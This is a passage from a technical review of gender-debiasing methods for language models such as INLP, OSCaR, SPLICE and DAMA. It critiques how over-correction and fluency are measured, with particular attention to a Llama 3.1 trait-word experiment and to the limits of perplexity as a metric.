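The first of these results is the best evidence here that INLP can reduce measured gender bias without making a model worse. Ability went up, so a loss of ability cannot explain the drop in bias. For race, however, INLP did not lower the bias score and made the models less accurate. It had similarly failed to reduce racial bias in GPT-2.

These models fill in missing words and do not write continuous text, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model continues from its own edited output.

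### Errors that build up from word to word

Simai and colleagues tested that situation with Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2. They used their encoder and decoder to change the gender in a hidden state rather than erase it, and did not include INLP in these tests. But they edited the last hidden state, just before the model scores its vocabulary, so their results are relevant to any edit made at that point.

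In one experiment, the model received biographies followed by a fixed cue to continue, and the decoder received the opposite gender label. After a single edit, the model gave more probability to words of the new gender than to words of the original one in 99.2% of cases. The edit also removed some information about the person's profession, since a new classifier's accuracy at predicting it from the hidden state fell from 56.2% to 49.5%.

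Repeating the edit at every word while the model wrote 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the unedited model's perplexity on the resulting text from 2.28 to 8.97. A decoder never rebuilds a hidden state exactly, so each edit adds a small error, and any wrong word that results becomes part of the context for the next word. After a few dozen words, the model may be continuing a passage it would not have written without the edits.

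To avoid this, Simai and colleagues kept the original hidden state $h$ and added only the difference between two decoder outputs:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the encoder, $d$ is the decoder, $c$ is the original gender, $c'$ is the new one, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 4, and the decoder returns 3.7 with the original gender and 5.7 with the new one. Replacing the 4 with the second output gives 5.7, which includes the decoder's error of −0.3. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the 4 gives 4 + 2 = 6. The error is the same in both outputs, so it cancels.

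The table compares the two forms with activation addition, which adds the same fixed vector to every hidden state. The counts of gendered words are from the generated text.

| Edit at every word | Perplexity | Words of the new gender | Words of the original gender | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 27 | 13 | 56.2% |
| Replacement | 8.97 | 8 | 0 | 49.5% |
| Added difference, β = 1 | 2.46 | 39 | 0 | 56.1% |
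| Activation addition | 2.36 | 32 | 3 | 56.2% |

Replacement was meant to produce more words of the new gender, but their number fell from 27 to 8. When Simai and colleagues looked at single predictions, the same edit had favoured those words almost every time. General damage to the text can therefore reduce the number of words of a given class in a whole passage, even if the edit makes them more probable at each step. The edit would look successful if judged only by the zero in the next column.

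A related test, which aimed to reduce toxic language in Qwen2.5-7B, helps separate the two causes. Replacing the hidden state at every word raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. The text broke down in the same way when the decoder received the original label and had nothing to change, so the damage came from rebuilding the hidden state, not from altering the property.

INLP has no decoder, so it cannot make this kind of error. But it deletes some context at every word, and that loss could build up through the text in the same way. A fair test would need a control like the one for Qwen, such as deleting the same number of random directions and checking whether the words of interest become just as rare.

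Experiments on generated text also need care with small differences. Simai and colleagues ran the unedited Qwen model on two types of graphics processor, and 232 of 1,000 continuations differed, even though the program always picked the most likely next word.

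## The Llama 3.1 experiment on trait words

In Mahesh's 2025 paper, 95.13% of the sentences that Llama 3.1 8B wrote after INLP contained none of the twenty trait words. This figure is the main basis for the worry about over-correction in generated text. Mahesh concludes that the projection removes about 95% of all trait words and destroys legitimate descriptions along with stereotypes. But the figure covers only the edited model, and three unedited models in the same paper also left out the trait words at least 79% of the time.

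### The task and the edit

Mahesh compared six ways to make a language model describe workers in a balanced way, including INLP. A sentence counted as balanced if it contained at least one of the ten agentic words and at least one of the ten communal words. "The architect was confident and supportive in their leadership", an example from the paper, meets this requirement. "The engineer was confident and driven" does not, because both adjectives describe agency.

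The twenty occupations came from Winogender, a set of test sentences for studying how software links occupations with pronouns. Each prompt had the form "The [occupation] was", and the model had to finish the sentence. It could do so without describing the worker's character, for example with "The engineer was late for the meeting".

To build the projection, Mahesh trained INLP's classifiers on 39 pairs of gendered words. The loop converged after 23 to 26 rounds, depending on the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and took about 20 seconds per seed. Mahesh then applied the projection to the model's final hidden state and generated 5,000 sentences with the edited model for each of three seeds, 15,000 in all.

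About 730 of those sentences contained at least one trait word. Only 13 or 14 sentences (0.09% of the total) contained both kinds, and they used four different pairs of words. With so many sentences, chance alone would move the main figure of 95.13% by only about a third of a percentage point.

The trait words that remained were fairly varied, so the edited model was not just repeating one adjective. Mahesh measured variety by entropy, which would be about 3.32 bits if a model used ten words equally often. INLP's sentences scored 1.956 bits, roughly equivalent to four equally common words. The unedited models scored between 0.79 and 1.18 bits, equivalent to about two.

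### Methods that aim for both kinds of word

Three of the other methods train or steer a model directly towards balanced sentences.

Ctrl-G steers the model away from sentences that would break the rule while it is generating text. It does this with a finite automaton, a simple program that tracks which required words have appeared. Every sentence therefore contained both kinds of trait word, but there were only 13 different pairs because the search procedure favoured very likely phrases such as "confident and caring". In a looser version that required a trait word of either kind, 99.69% of the sentences contained a trait word and none contained both kinds.

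Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired text. Mahesh used 750 balanced sentences. Afterwards, 99.87% of the model's outputs contained both kinds of trait word, and the outputs covered all 100 possible pairs. The training sentences used the same word lists as the evaluation, so this score shows that the model had learned the pattern, but not that it had become less biased.

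Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of sentences, here one balanced and one unbalanced, and rewards it for making the balanced sentence more likely relative to the unbalanced one. This worked badly. About 4.5% of the outputs had both kinds of trait word, and 66.3% had neither.

Mahesh attributes the failure to the reward being relative. If a balanced sentence starts with a probability of 0.1% and an unbalanced one with 10%, training that doubles the first probability and halves the second satisfies the preference better than before, but the unbalanced sentence is still 25 times as likely. Mahesh also argues that no method based on pairwise preferences can teach a rule of the form "both A and B". One experiment can't establish that, since a model that wrote only balanced sentences would also satisfy the preferences.

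| Method | No trait word | Both kinds | Different pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-4o | 87.2% | 0% | 0 | about 65 |
| Unedited Llama 4 Scout | 79.7% | 0% | 0 | about 65 |
| Unedited Llama 3.3 70B | 82.1% | 0% | 0 | 110.9 |
| INLP | 95.13% | 0.09% | 4 | 33.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.3% | about 4.5% | 24 | 76.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | at most 0.13% | 99.87% | 100 | 67.8 |
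| Ctrl-G, both kinds required | 0% | 100% | 13 | 29.5 |
| Ctrl-G, either kind required | 0.31% | 0% | 0 | 20.3 |

INLP does far worse than supervised fine-tuning and Ctrl-G at producing balanced sentences, but it wasn't designed around that goal. Fine-tuning provided examples of balanced sentences, preference optimisation marked them as better, and Ctrl-G had the requirement built in. INLP's classifiers were trained only on gendered words. The projection only deletes directions, so it can't make the model use an adjective. Even if it removed gender perfectly, the model could still write sentences without one, such as "The engineer was late for the meeting."

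### How much INLP removed

After INLP, 4.87% of sentences contained a trait word. The share of sentences without one doesn't measure how many trait words INLP removed, because some sentences had none before the projection. If INLP had eliminated 95% of the sentences with a trait word, about 97% of the original sentences would have contained one. No unedited model comes close to that share.

| Unedited model | Sentences with a trait word | Fall if INLP had started from this share |
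|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.9% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.3% | 76% |

A fall of 62% to 76% would still be a serious loss for anyone who wanted the model to describe people, but it would also mean that most of the sentences without a trait word would have lacked one anyway.

Even this range depends on an assumption, because Mahesh does not report how often the unedited Llama 3.1 8B uses trait words. The three models in the table had extra training to follow instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B is almost nine times as large as the edited model. INLP changed almost nothing if the unedited Llama 3.1 8B used a trait word in 5% of its sentences, but cut the rate by 88% if it did so in 40%.

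The results for preference optimisation come from the same model, so they help narrow down the unedited model's share. Mahesh observes that this training made individual trait words more frequent, and 33.7% of the resulting sentences contained at least one. The unedited model's share was therefore presumably lower than 33.7%. If the program chose words in the same way in both cases, the share fell by at most about 86% under INLP.

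INLP produced slightly more sentences with both kinds of trait word than the unedited models did: 13 or 14 (0.09%), compared with none. Filtering the unedited models' output didn't help, because Mahesh's filter had no balanced sentences to select.

Sentences with both kinds of trait word are also about as common as the rarity of trait words alone would predict. The shares of sentences with an agentic word and with a communal word add up to 4.96%, because 4.87% contain any trait word and the 0.09% that contain both kinds count twice. If the two kinds occurred independently, their expected overlap would be largest when each had half of that total. The overlap would then be 2.48% of 2.48%, or 0.06%, which is about nine sentences in 15,000. The edited model's failure to combine the two kinds is therefore not evidence of damage beyond the rarity of each.

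INLP may not have made both kinds of word rarer. Communal words outnumbered agentic ones by ten to one in the sentences from Llama 3.3 70B and by two to one in those from Llama 4 Scout. If the unedited Llama 3.1 8B resembled the 70B model, about 16% of its sentences had a communal word and fewer than 2% had an agentic one. INLP could then have made communal words much rarer while leaving agentic words as they were or making them slightly more common, as deleting a single gender direction can do. If the unedited model was more like Llama 4 Scout, with agentic words in nearly 7% of its sentences, both kinds must have become rarer.

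The paper also has no random-projection control, which would show how much of any fall comes from deleting two dozen directions of any kind.

### Trait words and gender bias

Mahesh's measure records whether trait words appear, but a stereotype depends on which words are used for which people. In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 sentences about nurses and 1,000 about mechanics. The table gives the number of sentences with each kind of trait word, assuming that no sentence has both kinds.

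| | Nurses, communal | Nurses, agentic | Mechanics, communal | Mechanics, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 70 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| After edit A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After edit B | 21 | 3 | 3 | 21 |

Both edits reduce the number of sentences with a trait word by 70%, from 160 to 48. Edit A removes the stereotype completely. With edit B, a nurse described with a trait word is seven times as likely to get a communal one as an agentic one, the same as before the edit. A count over all occupations gives the same result for both edits.

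Mahesh reports no direct measure of the gender bias that remains after INLP, such as a comparison between occupations or the frequency of "he" and "she" after each occupation. Mahesh still suggests using INLP where neutrality is the goal, such as anonymised screening of job applicants. A text without trait words may not be neutral, however. For example, "The nurse was late because she missed the bus" contains no trait word but assigns the nurse a gender.

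Measuring the gender gap before and after an intervention can reveal effects that a total would hide. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compares how agentic, as opposed to communal, a model's texts about men and women are. A prompt meant to reduce the gap sometimes widened it. In ChatGPT's biographies of Black people, the gap in favour of men grew from 3.38 to 18.68. In its reviews of White professors, a gap of 5.56 in favour of men became one of 16.84 in favour of women. The paper selected these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

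The short word lists are another limitation. The ten communal words don't include "kind", although Mahesh's own example of a stereotype describes a nurse as "kind and nurturing". They also omit "warm", which the study of reference letters found in descriptions of women. If INLP shifted probability from "nurturing" to "kind", the count of trait words would fall, even though the sentence would still describe the nurse's character in much the same way.

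Mahesh describes the edited model's sentences as uninformative and full of neutral words, which suggests that synonyms did not replace all the missing trait words. A classifier that labels whole sentences, like the one in *Contaminated Collaboration*, could show how many of the trait words were replaced by synonyms.

### Two uses of perplexity

Mahesh also presents INLP's sentences as fluent. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 Large, an older model used as the judge, was 33.57, compared with about 65 for the sentences from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, so GPT-2 Large typically assigned each word in INLP's sentences about twice as much probability. Mahesh attributes this to INLP changing only a small subspace and leaving the model's predictions otherwise unchanged. But if the predictions were unchanged, trait words would be as common as before. The low perplexity may instead mean that the sentences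 are dull.

Researchers use perplexity to measure either how well a model predicts text that people have written or how well a second model predicts the text it generates. Meade and colleagues used the first method on Wikipedia text, and GPT-2 scored 42.5 after INLP. Mahesh used the second method, and the resulting 33.57 measures how well GPT-2 Large predicted Llama's sentences. The lower score doesn't show a better result, because the two figures come from different models predicting different text.

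Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write each kind of perplexity as the sum of two parts. Let $T$ stand for human text, $M$ for the model under test, $J$ for the judge and $L$ for the number of tokens in a text. Then

$$\ln(\text{perplexity on human text}) = \frac{1}{L}\big[H(T) + \text{KL}(T \,\|\, M)\big]$$

$$\ln(\text{perplexity of generated text}) = \frac{1}{L}\big[H(M) + \text{KL}(M \,\|\, J)\big]$$

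The entropy $H$ measures how varied a source of text is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the second source's probabilities are from the first's, and is zero when they match.

In the first formula, the entropy is that of the human text, which is the same for every model, so a model can lower its perplexity only by predicting that text better. In the second, the entropy is that of the model's own output, so the model can lower its perplexity by writing less varied text, even if that text is less like human writing.

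An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that people continue "The nurse was" with "employed" 50% of the time, "kind" 25% and "nurturing" 25%, and that the judge has learned these proportions exactly. One model follows the same proportions. Another has become bland and writes "employed" 98% of the time and the other two words 1% each.

| Model | Perplexity of its text, according to the judge | Its perplexity on human text |
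|---|---|---|
| Follows human usage | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Bland | 2.03 | 10.1 |

The bland model scores better with the judge because its low entropy (0.11, compared with 1.04 for the first model) outweighs its divergence of 0.60 from the judge's proportions. It does much worse on human text because it gives a probability of only 1% to words that people use a quarter of the time.

### How dull or broken text gets a low score

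The same thing happens with real models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to continue passages from the web and to measure the perplexity of the continuations. Human-written text scored 12.38. Continuations produced by always picking the most likely next word scored 1.50, but 73.7% of them ended in a repeating phrase.

Holtzman and colleagues therefore argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible. Their method, nucleus sampling, picks each word at random from the smallest set of words that together hold most of the probability. Its text had a perplexity of 13.13, close to the human figure, and scored best on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities. Text with a perplexity of 3.48 scored very poorly on that measure.

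Franca and Tong show that nonsense can get a good perplexity score. One of their programs lists the 400 most common tokens in English web text in order of frequency, starts again when it reaches the end, and produces the same output every time. It scored 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained language model. On a collection of news sentences, a version with 64 tokens scored 29.4, much better than the 56.9 for the real sentences.

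A common safeguard is to report the variety of words within each text alongside perplexity. The nonsense program passes this check too, since 400 different tokens are a varied vocabulary. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves more generally that, for any probability distribution over a finite set of texts of the same length, some mixture of at most three of those texts has the same perplexity and average word variety. A model that could write only three different texts could therefore match, on both measures, a model that writes a much wider range.

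Perplexity may be especially misleading for text from models whose internal vectors have been edited. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge such text and found that perplexity did not agree with a separate measure of coherence. The suggested reason is that edited models can produce repetitive text. After a token has appeared twenty times in a row, a language model gives another repeat a high probability, so the perplexity is low even though the text is useless.

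None of this shows that INLP's sentences were repetitive or broken, and Mahesh describes them as natural. But a perplexity of 33.57 does not rule out blandness, and it is also hard to interpret because there is no human score to compare it with. GPT-2's perplexity on human text depends heavily on the material. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), 512-token passages from the web scored 25.4, about twice the figure Holtzman and colleagues reported for human text.

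Short sentences are even harder to judge by perplexity. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score sentences from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Most sentences shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones generally scored lower. "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" scored 187.9 on its own. The sentence before it scored 77.3, and the two together scored 60.6.

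Mahesh's task calls for sentences of 8 to 15 words, most of which would have fewer than 25 tokens. An average of 33.57 is very low for that length, which fits with the edited model having written predictable sentences. But the comparison is rough, because Wikipedia sentences contain many names and facts that a judge can't easily guess, while a sentence about an unnamed nurse may have none.

Small details of form also affect perplexity. When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from each text, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. A method whose sentences more often end without a full stop, for instance because of a length limit, will therefore look less fluent for a reason that has little to do with its word choice.

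The lack of trait words cannot by itself explain INLP's low perplexity. Ctrl-G's sentences had a perplexity of 20.3 when they had to contain one kind of trait word and 29.5 when they had to contain both, so sentences with trait words can be more predictable than INLP's. The method used to pick words from the model's probabilities also has a large effect on perplexity. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, changing only this method moved the perplexity of GPT-2 Large's text from about 1.5 to 22.7. Measuring how much the projection contributed to INLP's 33.57 would require sentences from the unedited Llama 3.1 8B, generated with the same settings.

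Measuring the edited model's perplexity on human-written descriptions of people would test more directly for over-correction. If the projection had made "nurturing" and "assertive" too unlikely, each use of either word would raise the perplexity.

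## Why ordinary adjectives share directions with gender

If deleting gender directions makes a model avoid words such as "nurturing" and "assertive", this may be because the words' output vectors lie partly along those directions. A language model learns a word's meaning from the texts it appears in. If "nurturing" appears mostly in texts about women, its vector acquires a female component, even though the word can describe a man just as well. Deleting that component affects every use of the word, including accurate ones.

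### How an adjective acquires a gender component

In the simplest form of training, each new word of text moves the output vector of every vocabulary word $v$ by

$$\eta\,\big(y_v - p(v)\big)\,h.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $p(v)$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The number $y_v$ is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all others. A word's vector therefore moves towards the hidden state when the word comes next and slightly away when it does not.

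In this invented example, contexts about women and contexts about men are equally common. The hidden states have a component of 1 along the gender direction in the female contexts and −1 in the male ones. "Nurturing" comes next in 3% of the female contexts and 1% of the male ones, but the model initially predicts 2% in both. The average push along the gender direction is (0.03 − 0.02) × 1 = 0.01 in the female contexts and (0.01 − 0.02) × (−1) = 0.01 in the male ones. Both pushes move "nurturing" towards the female side, and they stop only when the model predicts 3% in the female contexts and 1% in the male ones.

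Suppose an edit removes the gender component, so that the word's logit is halfway between its two old values in every context. If the total weight of the other words stays about the same, the new probability is the geometric mean of the old ones, √(0.03 × 0.01) = 1.7%. The old probabilities averaged 2%, so the model uses "nurturing" about 13% less often overall, although the edit removed only gender. If the word had been nine times as common in female contexts as in male ones, its use would have fallen by 40%.

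By the same arithmetic, a shared gender component is probably not enough to explain a very large loss. If Mahesh's model originally used trait words about as often as the unedited models in that paper, INLP cut their use by roughly 62% to 76%. A word would have to be about 26 to 67 times as common in one gender's contexts as in the other's to lose that much through gender alone, and few adjectives are likely to be that one-sided.

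### Gendered wording in real texts

A widely used list of gender-coded words comes from a 2011 study of job advertisements by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) draws on sentences that other researchers generated from this list and a larger one. Each sentence describes a person with at least one adjective stereotypically associated with women or men. Models reproduce such associations in their own writing, as Wan and colleagues found in reference letters.

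Letters written by people also contain gender cues, but weak ones. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme. The researchers hid the names, replaced male words such as "he" and "husband" with female ones, and trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender. The most accurate, DistilBERT, was right 63.3% of the time. Always guessing "male" would have been right 69% of the time, so DistilBERT's accuracy is not evidence that the edited letters still revealed gender.

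The macro F1 score is a better measure here, since it gives equal weight to how well a classifier identifies each gender. DistilBERT scored 0.577, compared with about 0.41 for always guessing "male" and 0.50 for guessing at random in the right proportions. When Alexander and colleagues masked the words that had most influenced the predictions, the score fell only to 0.55, so the remaining signal seems to be spread thinly over many words.

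Some of the cues fit the usual stereotypes. "Delightful", "wonderful" and "children" were associated with women, and "military" and "combat" with men. But "humble" and "respectful" were also associated with men, although both sound more communal than agentic. A gender direction learned from these letters might not separate agentic from communal adjectives cleanly.

Trait words are not among the most gendered words in word vectors either. Liang and colleagues' automatic search for the strongest male and female words flagged none of Mahesh's twenty. But INLP can still affect a word that leans only weakly toward one gender. In the word-count version of Ravfogel and colleagues' biography experiment, it strongly changed "specializes" and "practices" as well as pronouns. Neither verb has a gender, but both relate to a person's work, which a classifier can use as a clue to gender when men and women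 have different jobs.

More direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Mahesh edited. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) gave it prompts with stereotyped adjectives and occupations, including one about the gender of "the nurturing person", for which the stereotyped answer is "Female". On average, the stereotyped gender received 67.7% of the total probability given to the stereotyped gender, the opposite gender and a neutral answer. On factual prompts, where a word such as "woman" or "sister" determines the answer, the correct gender received 91.5%. The 67.7% figure combines adjectives with occupations, so it does not measure how strongly the model genders adjectives alone.

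Veloso and Schütze also traced the connections inside the model that produce these answers. For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The set they found for stereotyped words reproduced all of the model's behaviour on prompts that contained a pronoun instead. The model seems to use many of the same connections to infer gender from "nurturing" as from "she", which makes it hard to disable one inference without the other.

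These correlations don't prove that the training text caused the associations. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to test this for professions. The experimenters find documents that mention a profession for which a model shows gender bias, change all the pronouns that fit the stereotype to the opposite gender, and study the effect on the model's bias. A similar experiment for adjectives could show how much of the female component of "nurturing" comes from its use in texts about women.

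### Losing valid meanings along with stereotypes

A projection can also damage associations that nobody wants to remove. Dev, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *OSCAR* with natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch", because a matriarch is a woman by definition. A model that used GloVe vectors gave a 97% probability that the second sentence follows from the first.

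After a projection removed the gender information from the vectors, the probability fell to 16%. The model now gave 62% to the first sentence neither implying nor contradicting the second, and the remaining 22% to a contradiction. Dev and colleagues describe the edit only as projective debiasing, so it may not have been INLP. But they also tested INLP on about 47,000 pairs in which one sentence follows from the other and about 47,000 in which one contradicts the other.

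The table shows the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. In the neutral pairs, such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel", a model can answer incorrectly only by relying on a stereotype or another unsupported assumption.

| GloVe vectors | Neutral pairs | Pairs where the second sentence follows | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.1% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
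| Single projection | 38.2% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| INLP | 49.9% | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| OSCaR | 40.0% | 84.5% | 74.7% |

INLP reduced the stereotyped errors most but lost more valid gender information than a single projection did, even though this version of INLP exempted a list of words from the edit. Projecting a language model's last hidden state does not exempt any words in this way.

### Rotating one concept away from another

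Dev and colleagues propose a method called OSCaR, which finds a direction for each of two concepts that should be independent, such as gender and occupation. Instead of deleting either direction, it rotates the occupation direction until it is at right angles to the gender direction. The rotation happens only in the plane that contains the two directions, so the vectors' components outside that plane stay the same.

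Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the occupation direction is (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. OSCaR turns the occupation direction by 30 degrees, to (0, 1). "Nurse", an occupation word at (1, 1.73), moves to (0, 2), so it loses its gender component but keeps its length. "Matriarch", at (2, 0), lies along the gender direction and does not move. Words between the two directions turn by less than 30 degrees. A projection would instead move "nurse" to (0, 1.73) and "matriarch" to (0, 0).

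With GloVe, OSCaR did better than the single projection on all three measures in the table. It preserved more valid information than INLP but left more stereotyped errors. With vectors from the language model RoBERTa, OSCaR did better than INLP on both counts. It raised the average probability for neutral pairs from 34.9% to 56.6%, while INLP raised it to 42.8%, and it did not lower the probabilities for the other two kinds of pair.

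The main limitation is that the user must name the second concept in advance. For trait words, that concept could be the difference between agentic and communal adjectives. Rotating that axis away from gender might let "nurturing" and "assertive" keep their difference in meaning without leaning towards women or men, but Dev and colleagues tested occupations, not traits. Another limitation, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, is that a linear classifier can still detect gender in the result. "Matriarch", for example, keeps its gender component.

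### Separating factual gender from stereotypes

Several other methods try to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender, the kind that "queen" and "waitress" have by definition. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) describes an early one, which uses classifiers to find the components of a model's vectors that encode each kind of gender information, then filters out those that encode bias. This reduced the bias of gender-neutral profession names. The method depends on the two kinds of information occupying different components, but the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that they often don't.

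SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, allows for some overlap. It removes the covariance between the hidden states and the stereotype, which guards against linear classifiers that would detect the stereotype, while keeping the hidden states' covariance with a second label exactly the same. In a two-dimensional example, the stereotype's covariance points along (1, 0) and factual gender's along (1, 1). An ordinary projection that deletes (1, 0) changes (1, 1) to (0, 1). SPLICE could instead replace every vector $(a, b)$ with $(b, b)$, which sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

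They tested this on the last layer of Llama models, where Mahesh also applied INLP, and did not retrain the output vectors. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", and each profession had one score for its stereotyped gender and another for its factual gender. The table shows how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 3 8B. A value of 1 means the score had no influence.

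| Score | No edit | SPLICE | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Factual gender | 19.02 | 13.43 | 7.68 | 3.50 |

All three edits brought the influence of stereotypes close to 1. SAL and LEACE also greatly weakened the influence of factual gender, which confirms that an edit at this position can damage valid meanings in a modern language model. SPLICE, which is meant to protect factual gender, preserved more of its influence but exaggerated it in two Llama 2 models, from 15.7 to 24.3 in one and from 20.2 to 33.2 in the other. Holstege and colleagues did not include INLP in this test.

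SPLICE needs labels for whatever the user wants to keep. For trait words, someone would have to label contexts by whether a communal or an agentic adjective fits the person described. If those labels varied with the hidden states in exactly the same direction as gender, no linear edit could remove the gender signal and keep the trait signal.

### Projecting the model's weights

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* introduced DAMA, a method that changes the model's weights instead of its hidden states. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2024) first measured which parts of the model contributed most to gender bias. They settled on the upper-middle layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately.

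DAMA gives the model stereotyped prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and records the vectors inside these blocks. For each prompt, it searches for the block output that would make "he", "she" or "they" most likely. It then uses a statistical method called partial least squares to find the directions that best connect the prompts to these gendered outputs. DAMA multiplies the block's output weights by a projection that deletes those directions, 256 per layer in LLaMA 7B. The edited model is the same size as before and needs no extra step when it generates text.

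To test the result, Limisiewicz and colleagues subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" after each prompt and calculated how much the difference depended on a profession's stereotype and on its factual gender, each scored from −1 for female to 1 for male. In LLaMA 7B, the stereotype's coefficient fell from 0.235 to −0.005, but the coefficient for factual gender also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. With the stereotype held constant, moving from a word that is female by definition to one that is male by definition changed the difference by 0.64 before the edit and by only about 0.08 after it, so the edited model barely distinguished kings from queens when choosing a pronoun.

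Standard ability tests would have shown little of this damage. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 26.1 to 28.9, and accuracy on science and general knowledge questions barely changed.

A successor, 2DAMA, is meant to keep more information about factual gender. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) replaced partial least squares with a form of LEACE and compared how strongly each candidate direction varied with stereotypes and with factual gender. They kept directions in which the stereotype signal was weak relative to the factual one. The table gives the coefficients for Llama 3 8B.

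| Version | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

In this model, 2DAMA kept about 63% of the factual influence but also 53% of the stereotypical influence. It did better in Llama 2 13B, where it kept 64% of the factual influence and 49% of the stereotypical influence, but it still erased between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender in each edited layer.

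Losing factual gender can make translations less fair. In translations from English to German, where "the doctor" becomes "der Arzt" for a man and "die Ärztin" for a woman, the original model was somewhat better at rendering men's gender correctly than women's. DAMA with LEACE widened the gap from 3.7 to 10.0 points, while the gap was 3.3 with 2DAMA. 2DAMA was much less effective at limiting the gap in Czech, where it grew from 2.1 points to 17.7 with DAMA with LEACE and to 14.6 with 2DAMA.

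The analysis of Llama 2 13B also showed that factual gender had a strong signal in a few directions, while stereotypes had a weak signal spread over many. Mahesh's experiment trained INLP's classifiers on pairs of gendered words. These pairs differ by definition in gender, so the first directions INLP finds may mostly encode factual gender. They would include stereotypes about adjectives only where those stereotypes overlap with factual gender.

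### Switching off individual neurons

A neuron is a single unit in one of a model's feed-forward blocks. Some researchers try to reduce bias by setting selected neurons to zero. Veloso and Schütze did this in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the neurons that contributed most to its answers to stereotyped prompts.

| Neurons set to zero | Probability of the stereotyped gender | Probability of the correct gender on factual prompts |
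|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

Removing ten neurons had little effect on either stereotyping or factual accuracy. Removing fifty reduced stereotyping considerably, but the model then failed to give the correct gender on about one in ten factual prompts. The edit would have looked successful on a benchmark with only stereotyped prompts, which could not have detected these errors.

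You et al. looked for neurons tied to only one kind of wording (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral). They scored each neuron by how much more strongly and often it activated for one kind than for the others. While a model rewrote a sentence in feminine form, for example, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons and left the feminine ones on.

The effects on word counts were small. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, feminine words rose by 0.89 percentage points as a share of all words, and masculine words fell by 0.33 points. One annotator judged that 99.0% of the rewritten sentences had the intended gender, compared with 85.4% without the intervention, and a second annotator judged that 94.4% did, compared with 86.9%. They disagreed about the effect on meaning. One found that every sentence kept its main idea, while the other found that the share of sentences that did so fell from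 93.4% to 85.9%.

The method was less reliable for neutral wording. In the same test, keeping only the neutral neurons lowered the share of neutral words by 0.31 points. You et al. counted only pronouns and gendered nouns, such as "she" and "man", so their results don't show whether a model can change the gender of a sentence and still use "assertive" as often as before.

### What counts as over-correction

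How much losing trait words matters depends on what the text is for. Mahesh suggests using INLP for anonymised job screening, where plain wording may help because it gives the reader fewer clues to gender. A character reference or a portrait of a colleague needs to describe the person, and a balanced one may need both "decisive" and "caring". Text in which 95.13% of sentences have no trait word could suit screening but be inadequate for a reference or portrait.

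Alexander and colleagues argue that, even in screening, removing every gender cue from recommendation letters would also hide applicants' good qualities and important experiences. The words they masked include "leadership", "research" and "anesthesia". A letter for an anaesthesiology programme would be of little use if it could not mention anaesthesia, even if it hid the applicant's gender well. They suggest flagging gendered language to reviewers as one alternative to deleting it.

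One could define over-correction in a model that writes about people by comparing how often it uses a word before and after the edit. In the earlier example, "nurturing" came next in 3% of female contexts and 1% of male ones. If the edited model used the word at the same rate for both genders, anywhere between 1% and 3%, the change could result from removing gender alone. At 0.2%, the model would use the word less than it originally did for either gender, so the edit must have removed something else. Applying this test to Mahesh's experiment would require separate counts for male and female contexts from the unedited Llama 3.1 8B.

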